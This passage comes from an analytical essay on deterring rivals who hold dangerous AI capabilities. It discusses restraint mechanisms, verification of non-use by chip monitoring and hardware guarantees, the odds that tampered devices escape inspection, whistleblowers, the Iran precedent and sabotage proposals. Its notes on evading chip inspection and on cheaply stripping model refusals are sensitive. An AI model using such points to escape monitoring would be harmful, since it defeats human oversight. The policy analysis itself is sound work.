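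The limit is much looser for a system that could do serious but survivable damage. If B is 40, the rival waits unless it thinks exploitation is more likely than not. Limited capabilities are therefore easier to hold in reserve peacefully, but they also deter less.

### Restraint that leaves a threat in place

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes it very hard or impossible for the holder to attack later. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or systems that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. A harmless system might also invent a weapon or help build a more dangerous successor. The rival would also have to believe that no secret systems existed.

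A holder that solved all these problems would have no latent capability left, because it could no longer field the system in time and so would pose no threat. A state that wants to deter rivals needs measures that make its own unprovoked attack slower or less likely but leave it able to respond.

In theory, the best of these is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after the other side has attacked. Patell and Guest take the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. It lowers *u* without lowering *r*, but the weapon has to detect an attack, and both sides would have good reason to learn how to fool it. A limit on where a weapon can operate is simpler to build, because the weapon only has to track its own position. Neither limit suits software well, since the holder could keep an unrestricted copy.

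Another proposal is for the holder to put many of its AI chips in escrow by housing them in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the holder broke its promise. Everyone could see the buildings, and the holder would need many months to replace the lost capacity at home. But a small operation needs very few chips, so escrow could rule out only a sudden attack on a huge scale. The holder might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

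The holder could also arrange an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to its military data centers if it strikes first. The closest precedent is the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. If one party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

Laws can also add delay. An American president can currently limit reports of some covert actions to eight members of Congress, and Patell and Guest suggest tightening such exceptions. The wording of any new law would matter a lot. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no troops and be over within a week.

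These measures can strengthen a threat by slowing it down. In the table above, a holder that visibly lengthened its conversion time from one day to three months would nearly double the weight of its threat. But the rival would then have three months to attack first, so the delay makes sense only if the system can survive an attack. A public promise can also make the capability seem more imminent. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead others to think such weapons are close, which would alarm a rival but might suit a holder that wants its capability taken seriously.

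### Why a model is harder to account for than a warhead

An inspector can count warheads, seal their storage bunker and check the seal six months later. A model used in an attack stays on the same server, unchanged, so its use doesn't leave a gap as a missing warhead would, and a copy may be somewhere else. The lab's staff also use the model all day for legitimate work, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of that work as well as check whether the model was there. Even a capability test on attested hardware covers only the copy tested.

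Monitoring chips and workloads is the most obvious approach. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. Training runs are fairly visible, but the records that show whether a run was legal could also show how fast a country can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are and how its best lab works. Holders would therefore restrict the records, rivals would remain unsure and ask for more, and the fear of spying would grow.

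Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Verifying that an AI capability is unused is harder, because an agent breaking into a network and an agent fixing a customer's software can run on the same chips and draw the same power. A monitor would have to see what the agents were doing to tell them apart, and companies and armies keep that secret.

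Special hardware might reduce that conflict. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several more years to develop.

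Even then, non-use is the hardest thing to guarantee. A cheat would have to compromise a large number of chips to train a forbidden model, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a few would be enough to run one in forbidden ways, and a single chip might be enough to steal it. They suggest that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat has tampered with *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

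1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance is 63% for 1,000 devices. But an operation with 10,000 agents needs only 200 chips if each chip runs 50 agents, and the chance then falls to 18%. For ten devices it is 1%. Other checks, such as cameras in the factories and records of every chip, would improve these odds, but only for chips that the system covers.

The alternative is to rely on people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check whether a country is secretly doing banned research, and several of them would also help to check for secret use:

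- **Whistleblowers.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families.
- **Resident inspectors.** The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an agreement could place auditors inside AI labs in the same way.
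- **Surprise inspections.** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

Whistleblowers look the most promising, because a secret operation needs people even when it needs few chips, but they are less likely to expose a small team. If 20 people know about an operation and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is only 2%. Rewards and protection that raised each person's chance to 2% would raise the total to 33%. That might make a cautious government hesitate, but a rival could not treat a year without reports as proof that nothing was happening.

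### Preventive attack and the case of Iran

A rival that can neither trust the holder nor check on it may attack. Iran is the most important recent test, because it was very close to a bomb and wanted its enemies to take that into account. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (Brewer, 2026) examines the period from the Hamas attacks of October 2023 to January 2025. Iran at first treated its nuclear program as leverage. But being close to a bomb did not prevent major Israeli attacks on Iranian territory, and Brewer finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025.

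According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a 12-day Israeli and American campaign in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the uranium enrichment plants central to Iran's nuclear program. On February 28, 2026, the two countries attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

These events fit the idea that a short conversion time is dangerous without a believable promise of restraint, but they don't prove it. Iran and Israel had many other reasons to fight, and Iran had become easier to attack. NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* cites the heavy losses of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and the fall of the Syrian government in December 2024. An Iranian leader could also draw the opposite lesson, that being close to a bomb alarmed Iran's enemies without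 deterring them, and would then want to finish the bomb.

The attackers also had an assurance problem, because a government has little to gain from nuclear restraint if its enemies want to remove it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* argues that Iran accepted limits in 2015 after the United States separated its nuclear demands from its other complaints and Israel decided against air strikes. By contrast, *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear* (Gerami, 2026) describes the February campaign as an operation to change the regime.

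The attacks also made it harder to find out what Iran still had. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported in November that international inspectors had been unable to visit the bombed sites since June 2025. They had never seen another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared that year. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Stanford FSI's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* concludes that neither campaign solved the problem for long, because Iran can rebuild quickly.

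An attack on an AI holder would probably achieve even less, because hidden copies of the model would survive. The attack would also provoke the holder, giving it a strong reason to use those copies.

### The threat of sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states could keep each other from racing to superintelligence through a standing threat to disable dangerous AI projects. A government would hack such a project if possible and bomb it if necessary.

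Experts disagree about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place the three men at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues, who consider a preventive war over AI improbable, at the other. Patell and Guest also criticize a later article in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja assert that states can't trust each other with superintelligence but don't consider whether a state could earn that trust.

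The proposal is also weaker when the capability already exists, because sabotage can interrupt a training run but comes too late once the model is finished. Threatening visible projects gives developers a reason to hide them, and a holder that expects sabotage will be reluctant to show rivals anything. Schelling's point applies to the saboteur as well, since the holder gains nothing by holding back if it expects attacks on its data centers anyway.

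Holders are also likely to answer with threats of their own. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to protect AI systems. The experts' top choice was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging these systems. If both sides follow this advice, one will threaten to sabotage AI projects and the other will threaten to retaliate. A small break-in at a data center could then start a serious crisis.

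### When the holder's own government steps in

The first government to act on a company's signal may be its own. The US export control order of June 12, 2026, barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, including two it had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Express Tribune reports that Anthropic abruptly switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the curbs about three weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July Mythos was still open only to some "trusted" American organizations.

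The case confirms how little control a company has over its own models, so a foreign rival should give a company's promise of restraint little weight unless the company's government has made the same promise. Because customers were already using these models, the case can't show how a government would treat one that a company had never released.

The order contained no such promise. It limited only what foreigners could do with the models, while the Chinese authorities were worried about what the United States could do with them. President Trump also signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government a new frontier model for up to 30 days before their trusted partners get it. When an American company announces that it is holding a model back, a rival now has reason to suspect that American officials have already tried it.
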